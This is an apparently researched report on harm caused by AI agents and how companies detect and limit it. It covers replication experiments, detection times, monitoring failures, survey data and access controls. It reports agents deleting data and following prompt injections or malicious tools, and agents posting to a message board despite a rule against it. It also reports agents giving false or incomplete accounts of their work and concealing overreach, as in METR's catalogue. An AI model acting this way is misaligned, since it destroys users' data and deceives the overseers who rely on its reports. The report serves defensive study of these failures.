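| Model | All replications | No attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious or altered tools | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 62% | 1% |
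| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 62% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 67% | 0% |

All five models caused more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection. But attackers can also supply a malicious tool or alter one after a company has approved it, and the agents readily used these tools. When the researchers counted every kind of attack, three of the five models caused more harm with an attacker than without one. A company that protects its agents only against mistakes would still be exposed to malicious tools.

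Every session in the first four columns contained a hazard that had already caused a reported incident, so these percentages do not measure how often agents fail at ordinary work. The researchers also chose incidents to cover many combinations of setting and cause, so rare kinds of incident make up a larger share than they would in a random sample.

Three sessions are too few to judge one model on one incident, but five models together give 15 sessions in each condition. If agents caused harm in 5 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 15 controls, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found a statistically clear effect in 32 replications. In 23 others, some agents caused harm, but too few for a firm conclusion. Two had no control to compare with, and in the remaining 51 none of the five models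 caused harm.

The study's summary gives a higher success rate, 89% of replications, because the researchers retested those 51. Older or weaker models caused the reported harm in 23 of them with no changes to the replications, including one in which an agent sent someone cryptocurrency worth $441,000. The researchers reproduced another 16 after allowing the agent more steps, restoring a missing product detail or making similar corrections. The rate for the five main models on the original versions, 53% (57 of 108), is more relevant to a company choosing an agent now.

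The researchers could not reproduce the last 12 incidents. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including a version of the Kiro incident and a Terraform deletion. Public reports of such cases describe the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it, so the researchers had to guess the rest. An agent is unlikely to delete an environment without an apparent reason, so the failed Kiro replication is weak evidence about what happened at Amazon.

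Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications and none did in 51, so for most incidents the choice of model made little difference. The 2% is small partly because the replications varied so much, and the choice of model still matters a lot for an agent that reads email from strangers. In prompt injection tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of its sessions.

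On the 63 replications that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could complete, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 30 of the other replications and a setup error removed 15, so the researchers could not compare the models on the full set.

### Tests with commercial coding agents

The researchers ran the replications in a simple agent program they had written. A commercial product might behave better because its maker has added instructions and checks, so they also ran ten destructive-action replications in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with approval prompts turned off.

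In nine of the ten tests, neither product caused any harm. Both failed every time in the tenth, which recreates an incident with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work. The user asks the agent to reorganise a folder, but the computer has moved the files' contents to Apple's iCloud and left empty placeholders. The agent copies the placeholders and checks the copies against the originals. They match because both are empty, so the agent deletes the originals.

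Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, well below the overall rates in the table. This is probably because the two models rarely failed these ten tests, rather than because the products have better safeguards. In the researchers' own program, the same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions on the same tests. The close match suggests that the simple program is a fair substitute for a commercial coding agent, but the researchers did not make the same comparison for email assistants or other office agents.

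### Rebuilding the message board

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents left messages on a shared server. They used 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of them could not finish their task because another agent had received the decryption key they needed. A line in their configuration listed a message board, but nobody had told them to use it.

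Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it, the first after 62 seconds. When the configuration listed a read-only copy of a server instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. One ordinary line of configuration was therefore enough to prompt the requests, at least among agents that could not otherwise complete their work.

In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other agents, and 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. This result does not show that the rule encouraged them to post, because the instructions in that run also included a sentence about scoring that may have increased the pressure to finish.

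No agent obtained its key, because none of the agents that held keys opened the board. The experiment also did not come close to reproducing the attack itself, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems. It supports a modest precaution for companies that want agents to work separately, which is removing any shared service the agents could use to communicate, because telling them not to use it may not be enough.

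### Why the agents took the harmful step

The researchers changed one thing at a time to find out what would have prevented the harm. For each model, they used only the 7 to 11 replications in which it had failed most consistently, so the failure rates before any change are very high.

| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% to 98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
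| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| User's rule repeated in the request | 67% to 80% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note warned that the tests delete the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded best to such warnings, causing harm in 1 of 40 sessions. An irrelevant note of the same length had almost no effect, so the warning's effect came from its content.

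Giving agents a safe method helped little unless the user mentioned it. For example, the researchers gave agents a command that would run the same tests on a temporary database, but most agents still used the ordinary command. A company that provides a safe command therefore has to name it in the task or, better, make the ordinary command safe.

The warnings are of limited practical use because the researchers already knew the hazard. A company that knows its tests delete live data would do better to fix the tests. Warnings are more useful when software can detect a danger automatically. For instance, a hosting service could respond to a deletion request by warning that the disk holds a live database and requiring a second request to proceed.

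Wang and colleagues also restarted 208 harmful sessions from just before the harmful step and had the same model choose that step again with one edit to its input. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53 sessions). Some sessions had both causes.

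These results don't clearly favour giving a warning at the moment of action, the timing the researchers recommend. A cautious design would also include an earlier warning. In 19 sessions only the earlier warning worked, and in 6 only the later one did. In the 53 sessions where the agent had not seen the hazard, either warning was enough.

Warnings don't work for every model. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had information showing the hazard and took the harmful step anyway. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same in 15 of 49. No single edit prevented the harm in those sessions. For such models, a company needs a limit that does not depend on the agent's judgment.

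### Defences and their cost

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or from the fixes companies made afterward.

Asking the user to confirm an action eliminated the harm. None of the five models caused any in its 27 sessions with confirmation. Data-flow tracking also eliminated the harm, by recording where each piece of information came from and blocking transfers to places where it should not go.

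With limits built into the tools, such as narrower credentials, spending caps and lists of permitted actions, harm still occurred in 2% to 5% of sessions. Instructions and warning labels were less dependable. With them, the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in at most 7% of sessions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 28% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 26%. Reworded attacks weakened some of the checks.

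Harm can also depend on how a company approves a tool. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which a program checked at every use.

Confirmation appeared to make GPT-5.6-luna less useful. It finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without any defence (40%) and 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking (67%). With confirmation, it may have stopped to wait for an answer, or the user may have refused a step that the task needed.

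The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a defence. Confirmation is unlikely to have improved their performance. The tasks run with confirmation were different from those run without a defence, and may have been easier. The same problem affects the result for GPT-5.6-luna, so the study does not establish how much confirmation reduces the share of tasks finished.

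A model that caused no harm in 27 sessions could still have a true harm rate as high as about 12%. More importantly, the user in these sessions was a program that approved only actions the task had asked for. An employee who receives fifty requests a day may approve a harmful one out of fatigue or habit, particularly if the request shows only a command and not what it will delete.

### Agents' reports of their own work

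The study also tested whether a user could have learned of the harm from the agent's closing message. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%).

The agents were not necessarily lying. An agent that copies empty placeholders and finds that the copies match has no reason to report a loss. Wang and colleagues had another model examine 164 harmful sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent had not named the hazard before acting in any of them, although in 64 it had received output that revealed the hazard. Such an agent can easily write a false report that sounds sincere.

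Lemkin's agent falsely reported that a database could not be restored, and Ash falsely reported that it had deleted an email. Asking an agent again is a poor check because it may repeat its mistake.

Some agents conceal what they have done. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took some step to hide it. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 25. However, a list of known incidents would not include an agent that had successfully erased its traces.

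A better check is to examine the system that the agent changed. Throughout their tests, the researchers counted rows, compared files and read the mail that agents had sent. Companies can run similar checks on important data. In the Replit replication, counting the executive records before and after the session would reveal the loss, even if the agent reported only that it had fixed the search.

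## Why unusual behaviour goes unnoticed

How soon anyone notices an agent's unusual behaviour depends largely on whether the behaviour stops something people use from working. Counting the executive records at SaaStr would have revealed the deletion, but a count cannot show whether someone has copied records.

### Detection times in the reported cases

The table orders the main cases by detection time. Amazon's and Meta's cases come last because only the length of the outage or exposure is public.

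| Case | What happened first | What revealed it | Who noticed | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | An agent deleted a volume | The application stopped working | The founder | Under ten minutes |
| Summer Yue's mailbox | An agent began deleting email | She saw the deletions | The mailbox's owner | Probably minutes |
| SaaStr | An agent deleted a database | Records were missing | The founder | Probably within a day |
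| Drift | An attacker used a stolen token | Not published | Salesloft, Salesforce or both | 11 days |
| METR | An attacker used a stolen key | Usage that no evaluation explained | METR's staff | About three weeks |
| OpenAI | An agent left a note for other agents | An alert about unusual account activity | Security responders | 68 days |
| Amazon's Kiro | An agent deleted an environment | Not published | Not published | Unknown (outage reportedly lasted 13 hours) |
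| Meta | An agent posted an unapproved answer | Not published | Not published | Unknown (data open for almost two hours) |

In the three quickest cases, the person who noticed was already using or watching the affected system and could also do something about it. In a large company, the person who notices a problem and the person who can act on it are often different people. An employee who finds a record missing usually can't stop the agent and may not know that one exists.

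In the three slowest cases, customers and staff could keep working almost the whole time. At OpenAI, responders took the message-board server offline only when it failed.

These figures depend on when the count starts. Drift's 11 days become almost five months if counted from the attacker's first access to Salesloft's code. The cases are also too few and too different to measure how much a visible failure speeds up detection. Attackers, who try not to attract attention, caused two of the three slowest cases.

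### Failures that leave everything working

Copying data does not change the original, so Cloudflare's customer records worked as before after the attacker exported the support cases. Agents can also disclose data unnoticed when no attacker is involved. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A successful upload produces no error message, so a developer whose agent has finished the task has little reason to check where the screenshots went.

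Passwords can leak in a similar way. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses "don't ask again", the program saves the command in a file, including any password in it. Some developers have published that file along with their code. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories. A leaked key still works for its owner, so the owner gets no sign that anyone else has it.

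Excess access goes unnoticed for a different reason. Employees complain when they can't open a file, but they usually say nothing when they can open too many, and they may not even know that they can. METR's faulty sign-in page and the extra access at Meta were both examples of this.

False reports can also delay discovery because they give the user a reason to stop looking. For example, the agent Ash falsely claimed to have deleted a confidential email.

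An agent can repeat a failure that nobody notices. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the environment variables on the computer instead, which exposed live passwords. It repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for HR systems.

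Udinmwen's explanation is that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A new session normally starts without the previous conversation, so a warning given in one session has no effect on the next unless the agent program stores it and adds it to the new prompt. The ten sessions could have taken place over one day or several weeks, but in either case someone who had recognised the first exposure could have prevented most of the others. The assistant did admit the leak, but a company can't count on that, because agents often omit harm from their own reports.

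### Five points at which detection fails

Before anyone can stop an agent, several things have to go right in order. Detection can fail at any of these points:

1. No record exists. Canale and Soulis's detector, for example, could not find an agent inside a Linux virtual machine. None of the cases in the table clearly belongs here, probably because an incident that leaves no record seldom becomes a published case.
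2. The record does not show that an agent acted. The GitHub screenshots belong here, since the agents uploaded them under employees' accounts, and shared service accounts cause the same confusion. The Drift thefts at Cloudflare are the reverse, because the log credited the agent's integration with queries that an attacker had sent using its valid token.
3. Nobody reviews the record. Okta's logs contained the attacker's failed attempts to use a Drift token, but Okta found them only after it had heard about the thefts. The passwords in public Claude Code files and the assistant's ten sessions probably belong here too. Even specialists can lack a reviewer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had no purpose-built monitoring to watch a test in real time, although some agents in it went beyond their instructions.
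4. An alert or warning has no owner. A team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board in May, but the information did not reach the people who later decided to restart the tests. At PocketOS a similar gap delayed the recovery, because a Railway engineer thought a colleague was handling the request.
5. The person who sees the behaviour judges it normal. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious errors, and OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after an alert in June. The forum post at Meta may belong here as well, since the employee who read it treated it as an ordinary answer despite its bot label.

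In the SaaStr, PocketOS and Yue mailbox cases, the owners noticed the problem quickly, but the agents had already done the damage or were doing it faster than anyone could intervene. These cases therefore do not fit any of the points above. Amazon has published too little about how it discovered Kiro's deletion to show where that case fits.

OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* notes that Meta's agent passed every identity check. Such checks establish which account is acting and what it may do, but a correctly identified agent can still give bad advice.

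When a company fixes one step in its monitoring, the next step often fails instead. A company that starts keeping complete logs may have nobody to read them. If it then buys software that scans the logs and raises alerts, its staff may receive so many alerts that they begin to treat them as normal.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary ones.

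- False alerts: 99,999 × 0.005 ≈ 500 a day
- True alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a day
- Share of alerts that are true: 0.9 ÷ (500 + 0.9) ≈ 1 in 557

Checking about 500 alerts a day at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, more than five people can cover in a full working day. A reviewer who has just dismissed 300 alerts also has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

Even a detector that caught every harmful action would barely help, because 500 of every 501 alerts would be false. For half of all alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary action in 111,000.

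Narrower permissions can achieve much of this without a better detector. Suppose the harm is deleting customer records, and only 2,000 of the agents' 100,000 daily actions need an account that can delete anything. If the company gives the agents a read-only account for the other 98,000, those actions cannot delete records and the detector has to check only 2,000. It still raises 0.9 true alerts a day, but only about ten false ones, so one alert in 12 is true. One person can check them all in under an hour. This works only for harm that the permissions prevent. A read-only account can still copy the records, so the company would need a separate check for copying.

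A narrower permission may also prevent some of the harm. Suppose it blocks half of the harmful actions, while the detector still checks all 100,000 actions. Only about one alert in 1,100 is then true, but the number of harmful actions the detector misses falls from about 37 a year to 18. The share of true alerts measures how much of the reviewers' work is wasted, and it can fall even as the company becomes safer.

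The invented numbers are close to those of a real detector. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks an agent's actions before they happen, in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, the example above would produce about 400 false alerts a day, and roughly one alert in 480 would be true.

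Claude Code can tolerate false alerts because most alerts never reach a person. It blocks the flagged action and tells the agent to find a safer way, so a false alert usually leads to just one extra attempt. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a company sends every alert to its security staff, they have to deal with the false ones too.

The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

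In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Software can therefore fail at the fifth point, as people do.

### Approval prompts that people accept by habit

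Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions one at a time. That person can stop an action before it happens, but only if they pay attention to each prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article gave 93%. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

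Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the experiment measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have helped very little.

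These results may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and an engineer with a live database at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic also used the results to justify making its automatic check the default. The fall during a session seems more likely to apply at work, where people may see dozens of prompts a day. Users do push back when they have something substantial to judge, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

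Asking the user to confirm actions eliminated the harm in Wang and colleagues' study, but their simulated user never approved anything by habit. A person who refuses one dangerous command in seven would approve most of them. The session record would then show that a human had approved the action, which could lead an investigator to believe wrongly that someone had reviewed it.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Choosing "don't ask again" can save a password in a file.

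### Forgotten agents that keep their credentials

Nobody approves or watches the actions of an agent that everyone has forgotten. Arrakis Security, a vendor, analysed thousands of agents in its customers' production systems and found that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*).

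Some agents run only once a quarter, so the first figure includes some that are still in use. A schedule is less likely to explain 180 days without a run, so 44% is the better estimate of the share that are abandoned. Arrakis's customers may not be typical, and the company sells a remedy for abandoned agents.

Inactive agents keep their credentials and connections. About a quarter of them, or roughly 19% of all enabled agents, would start if anyone outside the company sent a request to the right web address, because they did not check who had sent it. An outsider who found such an address would not need to steal credentials, since the agent would use its own. The log would show activity by a known agent, and no employee would be waiting for the result and notice that it looked odd.

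Companies often lack a procedure for retiring agents. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 21% of respondents had a formal process for this, and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully. Arrakis's chief executive says nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

Agents that companies judged unsafe may still have access to company systems, because ending a pilot does not by itself revoke the agent's credentials. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers EMA's survey for Cequence. It reports that companies had paused, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and that most of these had real credentials that were never cleaned up. Security concerns were the leading reason for stopping a pilot.

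A long-idle agent should be easy to monitor. Any run after six months of inactivity is unusual, so an alert for it would produce few false alarms.

### What the surveys measured

In several surveys, the share of companies that have had incidents with agents ranges from about 20% to 88%. Vendors of security or management software paid for the main surveys.

The Cloud Security Alliance ran two of the surveys online and analysed the answers. The sponsors paid for the surveys and helped write the questions. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes the survey for Zenity, which received 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Of those respondents, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Only 16% were highly confident they could detect threats specific to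 agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

The same survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), states that for 58%, "detection and response take five hours or longer". This figure combines two stages, so it doesn't show how long companies take to notice a problem. A company that notices a problem in ten minutes and spends a day on repairs gives the same answer as one that needs a day to notice. The figure doesn't show how long containment takes either, because a company may stop an agent quickly and continue repairing the damage for days.

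It is also unclear which respondents the 58% is a share of. Zenity introduces the figure with "When incidents occur", which could mean that only the 47% with an incident answered. The figure would then describe about 121 organisations. If everyone answered, it would describe about 258, and some of them would have been guessing because they had not had an incident.

SecureWorld reports that in EMA's survey for Cequence, 32% of respondents said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% said they would need hours and manual work. Another 8% would discover it only at a scheduled review, and 4% only after measurable damage. These figures are leaders' estimates rather than measured times.

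The Cloud Security Alliance's second survey, for Token Security, received 418 responses in January 2026. In the past year, 65% of respondents had at least one agent-related incident and 82% discovered agents they had not known about (*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026). The title overstates the 82% finding, because the survey cannot show how many respondents still had unknown agents. Of all respondents, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of their agents, so at least half were confident despite having found an unknown agent in the past year.

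Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reports the highest rate, with 88% of surveyed firms having "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past twelve months. AI CERTs, a training company's site, gives the sample as 919 executives and practitioners, but Gravitee's press release mentions only 750 technology leaders. The other 169 may be the practitioners.

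Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) reports that the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed the 750 people in December 2025, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, at firms with at least 250 employees. This later release drops the word "suspected" from its headline claims and refers to firms reporting breaches and data leaks, so news coverage could present a mistaken suspicion as a breach.

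The lowest rate comes from NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey.

| Sponsor | Responses | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 164 | A security incident related to agents | 19.5% |
| Zenity | 445 | A security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
| Token Security | 418 | At least one agent-related incident, past year | 65% |
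| Cequence | 202 | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Gravitee | 750 or 919 | An incident experienced or suspected, past year | 88% |

Much of the difference between these rates is probably due to the surveys asking different questions. Cequence's 65% consists of 29% with measurable harm and 36% that caught the action before it did damage. If the survey had counted only harm, its rate would have been closer to NeuralTrust's than to Gravitee's.

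The companies also differed in how much they used agents. In NeuralTrust's survey, from August and September 2025, 46% of respondents had not started with agents. If all the incidents happened at companies that had started, the incident rate among those companies was about 36%. (The report's introduction says 72% have implemented or are scaling agents, which contradicts its detailed results.) The respondents also had different jobs. A technology chief may hear only about serious incidents, while a security analyst sees many small ones.

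None of these surveys measures undetected incidents, because respondents can report only what someone at their company noticed. Leaving mistaken suspicions aside:

share that report an incident = share that had one × share of those that noticed

If only six in ten companies with an incident noticed it, Zenity's 47% would imply that about 78% had one. If nine in ten noticed, the figure would be about 52%. The surveys provide no way to choose between these estimates.

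A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even if its agents behave no worse. Gravitee's figures by industry fit this. Of the five industries listed, healthcare had the smallest share of unmonitored agents (42%) and the highest reported incident rate (more than 90%). But the differences between industries are small, and healthcare firms also have more private data to lose.

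### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more detailed than the surveys because it describes individual cases. It contains 44 so far, 25 of which involved concealment, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

In all 44 cases a record existed and survived, which is useful evidence about the first point of failure. It does not show that anyone at an ordinary company would have read that record or judged it correctly.

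The selection problem also applies to agents that don't erase their traces, because METR could list only incidents that someone had caught. If agents had caused 100 such incidents and monitoring could reveal only these 44, METR would have the same list and could make the same statement about it. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

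The people who caught these incidents were also unusually well placed to do so. METR selected 18 as the most interesting of a larger number of cheating attempts in its own tests. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last two anonymously. AI developers and evaluators keep full session records and look for this kind of behaviour, but many of the companies in EMA's survey could not easily produce such records.

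## Limiting access and answering alerts

Much of the harm described so far depended on access the agent did not need, or continued because nobody acted on a warning. A company can address both problems before it connects an agent. Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads support tickets and edits customer records, and handles 400 tickets in an eight-hour day (all the shop's figures are invented). The agent shares a service account with a nightly export script, and the account can read, change or delete every customer's record. The account's key is in a configuration file and never expires. Alerts go to a shared mailbox. The shop redesigns this access in nine steps.

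### Narrowing what the agent can reach

First, the shop gives the agent its own account. Until now, a log entry could not show whether the agent or the export script had changed a record. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends separate keys for each agent and a register of approved agents, with no access for any agent missing from it. The extra work is mostly administrative, since someone has to keep the register up to date.

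Second, the shop limits the agent to the customer who opened the ticket. The ticketing system identifies the customer from their sign-in and passes the customer number to an access service, which opens only that record to the agent. The agent must not choose the customer itself, because a ticket could include the sentence "also send me the order history of customer 5120". This limit prevents bulk disclosure and edits to the wrong customer's record. It also prevents the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets a program with more access to act for them.

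Limiting an agent's access prevents it from completing some legitimate requests, such as merging a couple's two accounts. If 5% of 400 daily tickets go to staff for this reason and each takes six minutes, that adds two hours of work a day.

Third, the access service issues a credential that expires when the agent closes the ticket, or after 15 minutes. A thief who copied it could access one customer's record for only a few minutes, whereas Drift's stolen tokens worked for days on whole collections of records. NIST also points to methods that tie a token to a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. But the agent stops working whenever the access service does, and an attacker who took over the service could issue credentials for every customer, so the shop has to protect it especially well.

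### Actions that are hard to undo

Fourth, the shop requires a person's approval for irreversible actions. The agent can correct an address on its own, but a person must approve a deletion or a refund above $200. This addresses unchecked authority, one of the two leading causes in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. ASD's ACSC recommends that the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

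If 2% of tickets need approval and each takes three minutes, staff spend 24 minutes a day on them. Approving an edit on every ticket would take 20 hours a day, and staff would soon approve by habit. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone sign-in prompts until the person accepts one. It also warns that an agent can use requests for human input to ask for passwords. The shop's approval screen therefore accepts only yes or no and shows the record that would change. Requiring approval can also delay customers' requests, because a deletion requested on Friday night may wait until Monday.

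Fifth, the shop delays deletions in case someone approves one by mistake. An approved deletion hides the record at once, but a separate program under another account erases it only 14 days later. The delay should be long enough for someone to notice a mistake. Railway's 48 hours would be too short for an error that a customer discovers only with their next order. But a customer who asks for erasure may have a legal right to it within a set time, which limits the delay. The shop also uses extra storage to keep the old value of every field the agent edits, because a wrong address is harder to notice than a missing record.

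Sixth, the shop keeps backups under an account that the agent cannot use. This protects against a fault that wipes many records at once, and it avoids the arrangement at PocketOS, where the backups were on the same disk as the database. The shop has to pay for storage and spend perhaps half a day of someone's time each quarter on test restorations.

### Logs, alerts and retirement

Seventh, the database and the access service send their logs to a separate store that the agent cannot edit. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agent could not have deleted the logs if they had been in a separate store that it could not edit. Agents produce long, repetitive records, so storage costs money and important entries are hard to find. The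 logs also contain customers' details, which the shop has to protect.

Eighth, the shop replaces the shared mailbox with a rota that names one person to answer alerts on each shift. That person can suspend the agent without asking a manager. They write down what they found before closing an alert, and anyone who restarts the agent has to read those notes. The notes are meant to prevent a repeat of what happened at OpenAI, where earlier findings did not reach the people who decided on a restart.

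The earlier steps make the alerts more useful. Once the agent can open only one record per ticket, a refused request for another record is unusual enough to investigate. Under the old account, the same request would have succeeded. The shop has to pay staff to be on call and accept interruptions. A false alarm that stops the agent for an hour leaves about 50 tickets waiting.

Ninth, the shop removes access when it retires the agent, so that a forgotten agent does not keep credentials that still work. It disables the account, revokes the keys and closes any web address that can start the agent. As a backup, the account expires after six months unless its named owner renews it. A busy owner could forget to renew an agent that people still need. For companies with many systems, Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts automatically, among the tools they are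 considering.

In this example, the failed requests and approvals take nearly two and a half hours of staff time a day. Handling all 400 tickets by hand, at six minutes each, would take 40 hours. Most of the added work comes from requests that the agent cannot complete with its narrower access. The shop could reduce this work by building a separate procedure for merging accounts, without giving the agent access to every record again.

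### Do agents need new rules?

After all nine steps, the agent can still enter the wrong address in the right customer's record. People disagree about whether such mistakes call for new kinds of rules.

One side thinks companies should manage agents like other service accounts. *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) takes this position. The best argument for it is that the incidents involved over-powerful tokens, exposed keys and shared databases, which companies knew how to prevent long before they had agents. NIST says many of the access problems are the same ones "that have plagued identity management systems for decades". ASD's ACSC likewise advises companies to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. A separate set of rules for agents would need its own staff, and some risks might be covered by neither set.

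Others argue that fixed permissions are not enough because an agent's actions vary too much. Unlike a nightly export script, a support agent decides what to do as it works, and permission to change an address also allows it to enter a wrong one.

An agent's mistakes can also build on each other even when every action is within its permissions. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing-technology company, warns that an agent may respond to the effects of its first wrong decision with further harmful actions. Reid and colleagues write that small changes in wording can affect what a model does, and that researchers still find such unreliability hard to characterise. An agent that passed a review may therefore fail on a slightly different ticket.

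The first side can reply that employees are unpredictable too, and that companies manage them by limiting their authority, requiring second signatures and checking their finished work. Permissions are also becoming more precise. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, a standard that lets a program request permission for a specific action, such as one payment of a stated amount, instead of a category of actions.

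The second side replies that agents work faster, so they can make more mistakes before anyone notices. An employee who misreads addresses might get a few dozen wrong before a customer complains, while an agent could get hundreds wrong. This side therefore wants an agent's access reduced as soon as its behaviour looks wrong. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft is adding controls of this kind, which grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk rises. This is a product announcement, so it does not show how well the controls work. A mistaken risk score could also cut off an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

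Much of the worst damage in the reported cases happened because an agent or a thief had access that the task did not require, which supports the first side. But the second side is right that an agent can also do harm with the access it does need, as with the wrong answer on Meta's forum. A company has good reason to fix the old problems first, since checks on behaviour are less reliable and a narrow account limits the damage when those checks fail.

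### What official bodies ask for

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on May 1. The guidance is voluntary but stricter than many companies' practice. The agencies want companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. A strict reading would rule out the shop's agent, which edits personal data all day. Pan and colleagues found that many deployed agents already retrieved confidential data before the guidance appeared.

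The agencies also recommend giving an agent little access at first, extending it gradually, and being ready to revoke it. The shop could let the agent draft changes for a month before allowing it to make any itself.

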